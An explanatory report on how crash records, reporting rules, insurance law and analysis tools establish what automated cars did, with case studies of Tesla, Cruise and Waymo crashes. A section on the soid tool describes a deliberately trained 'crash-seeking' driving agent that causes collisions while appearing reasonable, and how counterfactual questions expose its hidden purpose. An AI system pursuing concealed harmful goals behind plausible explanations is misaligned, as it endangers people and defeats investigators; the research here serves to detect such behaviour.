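The DSSAD shows that the system switched on 31 minutes before the impact and did not then switch off, request a takeover or start an emergency manoeuvre. The event data recorder shows a steady 72 km/h until the impact. Together, these records establish that the system was driving and that the car did not brake.

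At least three faults would have left the same two records. Dirt on the sensors might have hidden the van. The software might have detected the van but misclassified it as something harmless, as it did here. Or the software might have requested ordinary braking and the brakes failed to respond because of an undetected fault. The DSSAD would record emergency braking and detected failures, but not an ordinary braking request. An insurer seeking reimbursement would pursue the person who should have cleaned the car in the first case, the software's maker in the second and perhaps the brake supplier in the third.

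The longer American record of twenty seconds would cover the last 400 metres instead of the last 100. It would show whether the car had slowed earlier, perhaps for a warning sign, but the three faults would still be indistinguishable.

Only the maker's log tells them apart, although, like the Tempe log, it gives the wrong label without the reason for it.

### What companies must report

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes on public roads that happen while either an automated driving system or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed is engaged.

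A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or was taken to hospital, that a vehicle hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or that an airbag deployed. If the car had an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle was towed away. Less serious crashes of these cars must be reported the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, as must some crashes with less damage. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

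An insurer can learn from these reports that a crash happened and get a first description of it, but they are poor evidence of whether the driver or the system was in control. A system counts as "engaged" if it was on, or if someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the crash's end. A car therefore counts even if its driver took over 20 seconds before the crash. Companies must also report allegations that they have not verified. NHTSA acknowledges that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported driver assistance as full automation, or the reverse.

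The published version can also omit the three items most useful to an insurer investigating the van crash: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Companies may claim that these are confidential, but NHTSA does not have to accept the claim.

### How an insurer handles the claim

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 was written to compensate victims before anyone has to explain the software. It applies to vehicles on an official list. Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is to replace that list.

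The insurer first pays the victim. If an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting injuries and for most damage to other people's property. The van's driver has to show that the car caused the crash and was driving itself, but not that it had a defect or that anyone was careless. The DSSAD and the speed record would normally be enough to show this. The insurer can reduce the payment if the van's driver was partly to blame, for example because he had left his lights off. A video would help more in deciding whether he was to blame than any log of the car's reasoning.

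Next the insurer has to decide whether the system or the person in the car's driving seat was driving. The answer may make little difference to the van's driver, because the same insurer would usually pay if a human had been driving carelessly. It can matter much more to the person in the driving seat, who can claim for her own injuries if the system was driving. If she was driving, she is the careless driver, and her compulsory insurance covers the people she hurt but not her.

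Two further defences depend on records. The insurer owes the person in charge nothing if the crash was wholly due to her carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. This defence needs evidence of the conditions and of the information the car had given her. The insurer can also limit what it pays an insured person who failed to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. A dated DSSAD entry with a software version largely settles whether this defence applies.

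Recovering the money is harder. Once the insurer has settled the claim, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent, and the insurer has two years to sue. But the 2018 Act does not make the car's maker liable. The insurer has to prove carelessness or a defect under the ordinary law, which the victim did not have to do, and it needs the maker's log to prove it.

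An insurer may lose money by investigating and suing over a single crash. Suppose the van claim cost £60,000, an investigation and lawsuit would cost £40,000, and the insurer puts its chance of winning at one half. It can expect to recover £30,000, which is less than it would spend, so it would do better to write off the loss. With ten similar crashes involving the same software, the expected recovery rises to £300,000, while the insurer needs to do much of the investigation only once. Large insurers are therefore better placed than a single claimant to discover a repeated fault, if they can tell which software version each car was running.

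### Who controls the data?

Pattinson and colleagues note that the law requires only a narrow set of data, and that anyone who wants more must ask the manufacturer or service provider and, if refused, go to court.

Some years ago the Association of British Insurers, the insurers' trade body, asked for a basic set of data from 30 seconds before a crash to 15 seconds after it. The data would cover the time and place, whether the system was on, when it had switched on and when the driver had last touched the controls. This would establish who was driving, but not why the car failed to stop. The National Physical Laboratory went further, advising that investigators should be able to interrogate the decision-making system after an incident, and that the car should store its key data streams before, during and after the incident. Omeiza and Kunze quote this advice in *Explainability*, from a Law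 Commission consultation.

The Law Commissions' final report in 2022 recommended a duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly and accurately. It also recommended keeping data for 39 months, because an injured person in England and Wales normally has three years to sue. A DSSAD that holds six months of entries could lose the crucial entry before the claim begins. The 2024 Act allows ministers to authorise a vehicle on condition that its data is collected and shared, and these powers are broad enough to help insurers. But the details depend on regulations, and a rule limited to DSSAD entries would make the recovery claim no easier than it is now.

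Privacy is the best argument against wide access to vehicle data. Dated location records show where someone has been, and a car's cameras film people who never agreed to it. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes event recorder data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, so an insurer usually needs consent or a court order to obtain it. An anonymous commenter asked NHTSA for stricter limits on third parties as the recordings get longer. A group from the engineering body IEEE warned that outsiders could copy or delete crash data through the car's diagnostic port, and proposed locking the port with encrypted keys.

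But privacy is a better reason to limit how much data leaves the car, and who sees it, than to refuse a claimant the fifteen seconds of data around her own crash. German law, for example, requires cars with automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system. If a third party needs those data to pursue or defend a claim over a crash involving the car, the owner must arrange for the third party to receive them. The normal retention period is six months, or three years if the car has been in a crash.

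Trade secrets are a different problem, because they protect the layer of data that explains the decision. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, including cars, a right to the data those products generate and to have it passed to someone else, such as an insurer. Its preamble excludes information that proprietary algorithms derive from the raw data, for example by combining data from several sensors. A manufacturer could argue that this exclusion covers "overhead sign, 120 metres". The right also belongs to the car's user, so the van's driver can't use it.

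German insurers have proposed that after a crash, the car send a copy of its records to an independent data trustee, which would release to each party what the law allowed. The maker could not then delay access or choose which records to release, and the insurer would not have to rely on its opponent's copy. The trustee could still release only what the car had sent. The proposal is sensible for DSSAD entries, which are small and easy to read. It is less convincing for full sensor logs, because somebody has to pay for the storage, one body would hold a great deal of sensitive footage, and the files may be unreadable without the maker's software.

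A more modest version would let the maker keep the logs but require it to deposit a digital fingerprint of each file with the neutral body straight after the crash. This would protect the maker's secrets, because the file's contents can't be worked out from the fingerprint, and it would expose later editing, because an altered file would no longer match. The claimant would still need a right to see the log.

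### When is a short report enough?

For most claims, a standard report could fit on a page and include the time and place, the software version, whether the system was on, any requests for the driver to take over, the speed before impact and a short video. If a self-driving car rolls into the back of a stationary one at 15 km/h and nobody disputes that the system was on, the insurer can pay the claim using that report, and requesting the neural network's outputs would cost more than replacing the bumper.

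The maker's logs become necessary when the outcome depends on something the standard report cannot show. The user might say that she pressed the brake and the car did not respond. The maker might say that rain hid the van, or blame a supplier. An insurer might suspect the same fault in a dozen crashes. In each case, the parties can agree on every number in the standard report and still disagree about who should pay.

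An insurer often can't tell in the first week which kind of claim it has. Even when the case looks simple, it should immediately ask the maker to preserve the logs and the exact software version, though it can read the logs later.

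## What did the logs show in disputed crashes?

The first account of a crash usually comes from a driver or a company, before anyone else has read the car's records. In several disputes, the records later contradicted that account or added a fact that changed its meaning. The privately owned Teslas in the Florida, Colorado and Texas crashes described here had only driver assistance. The Cruise and Waymo cars and Tesla's robotaxis used automated driving systems.

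### Florida, 2019: what the car recorded

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla Model S on Autopilot. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

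The best guide to the undisputed facts is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling. McGee gave the first account, telling the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking and telling police that he had dropped his phone, run the stop sign and been using cruise control. Most of this was right, but he also said he had braked when he sat up, and the car did not brake before the impact. He also mentioned only cruise control, not Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that was steering.

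The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no warning of these obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. The car had displayed a message 66 seconds before the crash that cruise control would not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact without recording a cause. The car was then travelling at 62 mph about 46 metres from the Tahoe, too close for anyone to stop.

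Detecting the Tahoe without braking for it does not by itself prove that the car malfunctioned. In a motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the car's systems dealt with hazards in its own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' expert in crash reconstruction, had not firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated.

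Even the number of warnings was unclear. The court's order states that McGee received no alert in the last 66 seconds, but it also says a visual alert accompanied Autopilot's shutdown. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds.

### How the missing file came to light

The plaintiffs spent years trying to get Tesla's copy of the crash data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) reconstructs the dispute from the trial transcripts. Electrek is strongly critical of Tesla, but it quotes testimony for the main steps in its account.

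Within about three minutes of the crash, the car bundled its video, sensor data and event recorder data into one file, sent it to Tesla's servers and deleted the local copy. A police investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to ask for in a letter. Tesla then sent call logs and the owner's manual, but not the crash data. In June 2019 the investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said its data was corrupted. When the plaintiffs later asked for the file, Tesla said it did not exist.

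In late 2024 the court let outside engineers copy the computer's memory bit by bit. Deleted files often leave traces, and Moore found this one's name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a code computed from its contents that helps identify it. The plaintiffs used these details to demand Tesla's server logs. In May 2025, facing a hearing on possible penalties, Tesla produced the file.

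According to Electrek, the recovered data showed that Autosteer was controlling the car and that the system never alerted McGee to take over immediately. The car's map marked the area as a restricted Autosteer zone, but Autopilot stayed on. This helped the plaintiffs argue that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, because the car apparently already had the information to do so.

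Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. In its motion, Tesla says that the judge found no cover-up and that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. Its opponents describe the episode very differently. The police and the family went without the file for six years, whether Tesla hid it or lost track of it.

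### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

The plaintiffs could win even if McGee was partly at fault. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that such features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary threats and get hit from behind. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards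 $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the first two as the main theories of defect and the verdict as a sign that the jury agreed with them.

McGee's history was more useful to the argument about monitoring drivers than the last few seconds of data. Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

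No log could show whether McGee would have reached for his phone if the car had lacked Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that any opinion on this would be speculative.

It is also unclear how much the missing file influenced the jury. According to Tesla, the judge ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla's motion quotes Cummings telling the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

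Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A trade association for insurers joined the Chamber's brief, even though insurers may themselves want to recover money from car makers. The plaintiffs replied that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) described Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

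### Cruise: a true account with the worst part missing

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise told reporters that a human-driven car had struck her first and that its own car had then braked aggressively to minimise the impact.

Both statements were true. But according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's driverless permits, the car stopped and then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for one from the side, so the car had pulled out of traffic instead of staying still.

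A reader of Cruise's first account would conclude that the other driver had caused the injuries and that the software had limited them. Every sentence in the account was true, but it left out that the car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, which makes that conclusion untenable. The dragging also reveals a different fault, because software that brakes properly before a collision can still behave dangerously after it.

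The department said that Cruise had shown it a video ending at the first stop, while Cruise said that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection. It found that they had not mentioned the dragging because they expected regulators to see it in the video.

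Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, after a $112,500 penalty from California's Public Utilities Commission. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. An omission can therefore amount to a false report when the law requires a company to describe the whole crash.

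### When the records help the manufacturer

In a Colorado crash, the records contradicted the account of the dead driver's family. Hans Von Ohain, a Tesla employee, died on 16 May 2022 when his Model 3 left the road, hit a tree and caught fire. His widow, Nora Bass, sued Tesla, alleging that Autopilot had suddenly veered right and prevented him from steering back.

*Hans Von Ohain Killed in Crash By Driving Drunk, Argues Tesla* reports that the event data recorder showed the car travelling at 88 mph in the last five seconds before the crash, 48 mph over the speed limit. Von Ohain's blood alcohol was about three times the legal limit. Tesla says the recorder proved that Autopilot was not engaged when the car crashed. The vehicle's data shows that Autopilot had changed from "Active" to "Off" ten minutes earlier.

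The entry from ten minutes before the crash is too old to have come from an event data recorder, so it probably came from another record in the car. That entry alone would not rule out that Von Ohain had switched Autopilot back on. Autopilot's status in the final seconds is better evidence, if the recorder stored it, as Tesla says it did.

This time Tesla complained that the Colorado State Patrol had given the recorder to the plaintiff's lawyers and their expert in July 2022, but that Tesla could not inspect it until September 2025. Tesla asked the court to end the case and said that Bass's lawyers had confirmed they were no longer claiming a defect in Autopilot. If so, the claim ended because her lawyers dropped it, not because a judge or jury rejected it.

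The NTSB reached a conclusion similar to Tesla's after a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. It found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator in the Florida crash, but both sides agreed that he never pressed it by more than 20 per cent and that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. What pressing the accelerator implies about Autopilot therefore depends on how far the driver pressed it.

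### A driver somewhere else

When a robotaxi crashes, it's possible that neither its software nor anyone inside it was driving. Tesla, which began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, relaying a TechCrunch article, describes the crash narratives that became public in 2026.

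In July 2025 a safety monitor in one car asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the car's speed and drove it over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers.

Without the narratives, a reader would probably have blamed the software for both collisions. According to the narratives, a human was controlling the car in each crash, but this does not entirely clear the software, since something made the monitor ask for help in the first one. Tesla also wrote the narratives itself, so an investigator would still want the log of who controlled the car and when. Engadget does not mention a lawsuit or penalty over either crash.

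### Waymo's careful human

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Based on its peer-reviewed model, Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

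The comparison is plausible within its limits, because the human would only have to react slightly later than the car. If the child came into view 8 metres ahead and either driver could brake at 8 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that the car started braking after about 0.64 seconds and that the human would have started after about 0.90 seconds.

But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been travelling at 17 mph. Under the same assumptions, a human driving at 12 mph would have stopped in

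5.4 × 0.90 + 5.4² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 6.7 metres

and would not have touched the child. A careful driver might well have slowed down beside a school with children about and vehicles blocking the view. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had been cautious enough in those conditions. Waymo's estimate cannot answer that question, because it compares how quickly the drivers would have reacted, not how they would have approached the school.

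Waymo also gave an explanation after one of its cars drove around a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta in September 2025. The company said that the bus had been partly blocking a driveway, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car. NHTSA began investigating in October. Austin's school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year.

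A blocked view might explain the Atlanta incident, but it does not explain the pattern of violations in Austin well. In December Waymo filed a recall covering the software in about 3,000 cars, formally acknowledging a safety defect. The Austin school district said violations had continued after Waymo changed the software, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

### Which disputes reach the public?

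The disputes that reach the public are not a representative sample, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often first accounts are wrong or how often companies withhold data. Fortune (2025) reported that courts had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla and that Tesla had settled others before trial. Tesla could have avoided a jury trial in the Florida case by accepting a $60 million settlement offer. After the verdict, it settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

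Court cases and news reports can understate or overstate how often logs contradict the manufacturer's account. Suppose this happens in 20 of 100 disputes. If the manufacturer settles 18 of those 20 and fights the other 2 in court, along with 40 of the remaining 80, the logs will contradict its account in 2 of 42 trials, or about 5 per cent. If reporters cover all 20 contradictions but only 5 of the other disputes, the logs will contradict its account in 20 of 25 reported disputes, or 80 per cent.

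The sample is also of little use for judging whether automation makes driving safer, because it contains no uneventful journeys and few minor collisions. Lawsuit outcomes are no better a guide. In *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Marquette University Law School noted that people had linked Autopilot to more than a dozen deaths in the United States before any court made a significant finding of liability against Tesla. This could mean that Autopilot was rarely at fault, the law favoured the manufacturer, or Tesla settled the cases it was most likely to lose. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the logs often stay private when a case settles before trial.

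## Can the driving software be questioned after a crash?

A crash log shows what a car did in one situation. An investigator who also has the program can ask what the car would have done in others, for instance if another car had signalled differently.

### Turning the program into logic

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid that answers an investigator's questions with a proof. The investigator can ask a factual question (did the car enter the junction?), a "might" question (would it have waited in at least one situation of this kind?) or a "would" question (would it have waited in every situation of this kind?).

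A tiny invented program shows how this works. It follows three rules at a junction:

- If the other car is signalling right, go.
- Otherwise, if the other car is more than 15 metres away, go.
- Otherwise, wait.

The investigation then has four steps:

1. **Turn the log into constraints.** The log becomes a list of equations, such as signal = right and distance = 8.
2. **Change or relax a fact.** The investigator replaces "signal = right" with "signal = straight", and lets the distance be anything from 5 to 20 metres. soid excludes the situation that really happened, so that it cannot count as the answer to a hypothetical question.
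3. **Translate the code.** In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and follows every branch that the constraints allow. Here one branch leads to "go" if the distance is above 15, and another to "wait" if it is not.
4. **Search for an answer.** A solver, which is software that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions, looks for a situation that settles the question.

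Might the program have waited? Yes, because the solver finds a case, such as a distance of 8 metres. Would it always have waited? No, because at 18 metres it goes. If *C* is the set of situations and *P*(*x*) is what the program does in situation *x*, the two questions are:

- might: is there an *x* in *C* for which *P*(*x*) = wait?
- would: is *P*(*x*) = wait for every *x* in *C*?

If the solver shows that no exception exists, it has proved that the program would have waited every time. Ordinary testing can't prove this. Tests at 6, 8, 10 and 14 metres, for example, would all end in waiting and miss the exception. The exception also helps investigators choose their next question, much as a witness's answer does.

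### Three cars that made the same move

Judson and colleagues demonstrate soid on a crash at a simulated junction. Another car has priority and appears to be signalling right. The automated car pulls out, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The automated car is to blame because it did not have priority, but its maker's liability could depend heavily on which of three kinds of car it was:

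- A reasonable car pulls out because the other car seems to be turning off.
- An impatient car pulls out whatever the risk.
- A crash-seeking car causes collisions when it can do so without blatantly breaking traffic law, perhaps for insurance fraud. If there seems to be no chance of a collision, it drives on.

The reasonable car and the crash-seeking car would have the same verbal explanation, that a crash was unlikely and moving forward brought the car closer to its goal. Two counterfactual questions distinguish all three.

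A different turn signal could have led the reasonable car to stay where it was, because it would wait for a car that was going straight on. The impatient car would have moved anyway. So would the crash-seeking car, because it can hit a car that is going straight on.

Would the automated car have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn? The answer is no for the reasonable and impatient cars, which would have gone, and yes for the crash-seeking car, which would have waited to lure the other car into its path. The pairs of answers are yes/no for the reasonable car, no/no for the impatient one and no/yes for the crash-seeking one.

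To test this, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a small driving program by reinforcement learning. The versions shared the same code but earned different rewards. The crash-seeking version, for example, gained 500 points for a collision and 50 for finishing its journey. soid gave these answers:

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Paths through the code | Seconds |
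|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4.2 |
| With a different signal, might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | No | 3 | 7.7 to 7.8 |
| The same, with an irrelevant third car nearby | Yes | No | No | 3 | 16.3 to 16.7 |
| With a different signal or position of the other car, might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 139 to 280 |

The last row only approximates the question about arriving first, because the other car's signal could vary as well as its position. The reasonable car therefore gets a "yes" for situations in which it would have given way. The answers still distinguish the three cars, but the published results do not include the "no" expected for the reasonable car in the example. To get it, an investigator would have to fix the signal and consider only positions that give the automated car priority.

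Two questions can distinguish these three cars, but not every possible car. Suppose a programming error reversed the priority rule, so that the car went when it should have waited and waited when it should have gone. Its answers would be no/yes, the same as the crash-seeking car's. To tell them apart, the investigator could ask what happens if the automated car arrives first and the other car is signalling right. The car with the error would still wait, while a crash-seeking car would have no reason to. Judson and colleagues treat "purpose" as a description of what a program's decisions are consistent with, and leave the investigator to decide when to stop asking.

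### What the proof covers

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues describe the answers from their tool, soid, as "rigorously proven", but the proof applies only to the program and log that the investigator receives. soid needs access to the code and assumes that the log is accurate, that this code was driving the car, and that the same input always produces the same output. A company could defeat the tool by giving the investigator a corrected version of the software.

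With that access, the investigator only needs to know what the program's inputs and outputs mean. soid analyses the whole program, including the ordinary code around any learned component. In a second test, a medical program read pounds and inches as kilograms and metres, so it calculated the wrong body mass index. Its decision tree was correct, but with the wrong index the program classified a patient as low risk. soid took 4 seconds to find that a different weight would have led to a high-risk result. A driving program that confused feet with metres would have a similar fault, and an analysis of its neural network alone would miss it.

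soid's answers are about decisions, not outcomes. It holds the surroundings fixed after the moment the investigator chooses, so it can prove that the car would have decided to brake but not that braking would have prevented the crash. This spares the investigator from having to model how other drivers would have reacted. But a court that must decide whether a defect caused an injury also needs to know how the scene would have ended.

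Judson and colleagues also describe an invented crash in which blame depends on how a car used outside information. A roadside system wrongly warns an automated car of a cyclist. The person crossing is actually a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, and the car detects her too late to stop. If the car braked because of the warning, and would have braked harder if warned of a pedestrian, the roadside system bears much of the blame. If the warning made no difference to its braking, the car is more clearly at fault. The log records the warning and the braking, but only the counterfactual question can show how a correct warning would have changed the braking.

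### Why neural networks are a problem

soid does not yet support deep neural networks, which makes it unsuitable for most of the software in a modern automated car. Judson and colleagues propose adding specialised solvers for networks but have not shown that this works.

The difficulty is partly the number of branches. A common kind of artificial neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so each neuron creates two cases. Twenty neurons create up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a driving network has far more than twenty. A good solver can rule out many combinations at once, but the time needed still rises quickly, even in a small program. In the benchmarks, letting the other car's position vary increased the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the time by a factor of 20 to 30.

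In the small program, the investigator can move the other car by changing one number, but a network that reads camera images has no variable for the car's position. Moving the car back by a metre means changing thousands of pixels consistently, and a solver that was free to alter them could return an image that no camera would take. For now, soid is best suited to readable parts of a car's software, such as a rule-based planner that receives a list of detected objects.

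### Measuring evidence of intention

Some of the same researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a car's behaviour suggests a purpose when outcomes depend partly on chance. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) model the scene as a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. Software then calculates the car's "scope of agency", which is how much it could have influenced an event such as hitting a pedestrian. The researchers find evidence of intention if this scope is large and the car's choices were close to the best ones for causing the event.

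Suppose the car's choices could have made the probability of a collision anything from 10 to 90 per cent, and its actual choices made it 85 per cent. That is (85 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 94 per cent of the way from the lowest probability to the highest. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that continues this work, calls this fraction the intention quotient. On black ice the range might be only 88 to 90 per cent. The fraction would reveal little in that case, because even a car doing its best to avoid the pedestrian would probably have hit her.

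This method can deal with chance, but unlike soid, it needs a model of how the surroundings behave. The two sides in a lawsuit might supply different probabilities for that model. A high fraction can also have an innocent explanation. A car that never detected the pedestrian might drive straight at her and so get a high fraction, because that path is close to the most likely to hit her. The investigator therefore has to check what the car perceived before calling the collision intentional.

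### Replaying the scene

A more practical way to question a neural network is to replay the crash. An engineer loads the logged scene into a simulator, changes one fact and lets the software drive. CEMA similarly simulates many ways a scene could have continued. For a replay, the engineer needs a working copy of the software but does not have to translate it into logic. However, each run tests only one situation, so a hundred safe runs do not prove that the next would be safe.

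The recorded sensor data are no longer valid once the car leaves its original path. If the changed fact makes the car brake at 3 metres per second squared, after two seconds it is ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 metres behind its logged position, and the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. The simulator then has to generate new images, and the network may react to their artificial look, as Alpamayo-1.5 probably did in the CARLA simulator.

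Other road users would have reacted too. For example, a car might be following 25 metres behind the automated car at 20 metres per second, able to brake just as hard. If its driver takes one second to react, she uses up 20 metres of the gap and stops in time. If she takes one and a half seconds, she needs 30 metres and hits the automated car. Whether the replay shows a crash would therefore depend on a reaction time that the engineer chose. Replaying the following car's recorded motion would be worse, because the car would not react at all.

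Randomness can make two runs of the same scene end differently. Some driving models start each trajectory from random numbers, and small differences in a computer's timing can change which sensor reading the software uses. If the car crashes in 60 of 100 runs with a muddy sign and 52 of 100 with a clean one, the difference could easily be due to chance. The engineer should fix the random numbers where possible, repeat each test many times and report the counts.

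Finally, the replay has to use the exact software, settings and map that were in the car, and Uber's reconstruction of the Tempe crash did not.

An engineer can detect many of these errors by first replaying the scene with nothing changed. If the simulated car does not crash as the real one did, its behaviour in altered scenes is weak evidence. The simulated car could also hit the same object for a different reason, so the engineer should check that the software's intermediate results, such as its labels for objects, match those in the log.

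### Searching for the causes of a crash

An engineer replaying a crash must still choose which fact to change. If each of 15 objects in a scene can be kept or removed, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. In June 2026, The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* reported that researchers at King's College London had built a tool that works backwards from a crash to its causes. The underlying research is Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues' *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026).

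They define an explanation as a set of objects that reproduces the crash when everything else is removed, but no longer does if any object in the set is removed too. This differs from the but-for test that courts usually apply. Elimelech and colleagues give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. If one match is enough to burn it down, neither arsonist passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned anyway. Under the definition above, either match is a sufficient explanation.

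Two further conditions prevent misleading results. The car's sensors must have observed every object in the explanation, since something beyond the point of the crash cannot have influenced the driving. The crash must also be of the same type as the original, which in these tests means the car hits the same obstacle. If removing one obstacle makes the car hit another, the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash.

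Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 simulated crashes of a car with a neural controller. Their guided search first removes obstacles at random, estimates from the results how much each one matters, and tries the most important ones together. It then drops any that it does not need. The median number of simulation runs, including 200 for the estimates, was:

| Obstacles in the scene | Trying every combination | Guided search |
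|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

Guided search takes more computation in simple scenes and about a third as much in the most complicated ones. The Brighter Side of News repeats a claim that the reduction is "orders of magnitude". The closest result in the paper comes from a version that skips the final trimming. With 15 obstacles, that version needed only 109 runs, but its typical explanation contained 9.5 obstacles when 3 were enough.

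An engineer can use a sufficient explanation to reproduce a crash, but it does not show how to prevent the crash. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate this with a scene in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to make the car hit obstacle 6. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it. The researchers call a set like this a necessary explanation, meaning that the outcome changes only if the whole set is removed. An investigator who stopped at the first sufficient set could wrongly conclude that the car would have been safe without obstacle 3.

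Removing an object is also a crude test, since it treats a barrel that had to move by ten centimetres like one that had to vanish. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore shift obstacles and score each one by

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the crash. In one scene, removing any of five obstacles would have prevented it, so the older method scored them all at 1. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that together reproduced the crash. In two driving simulators, this ranking generally found explanations in fewer runs.

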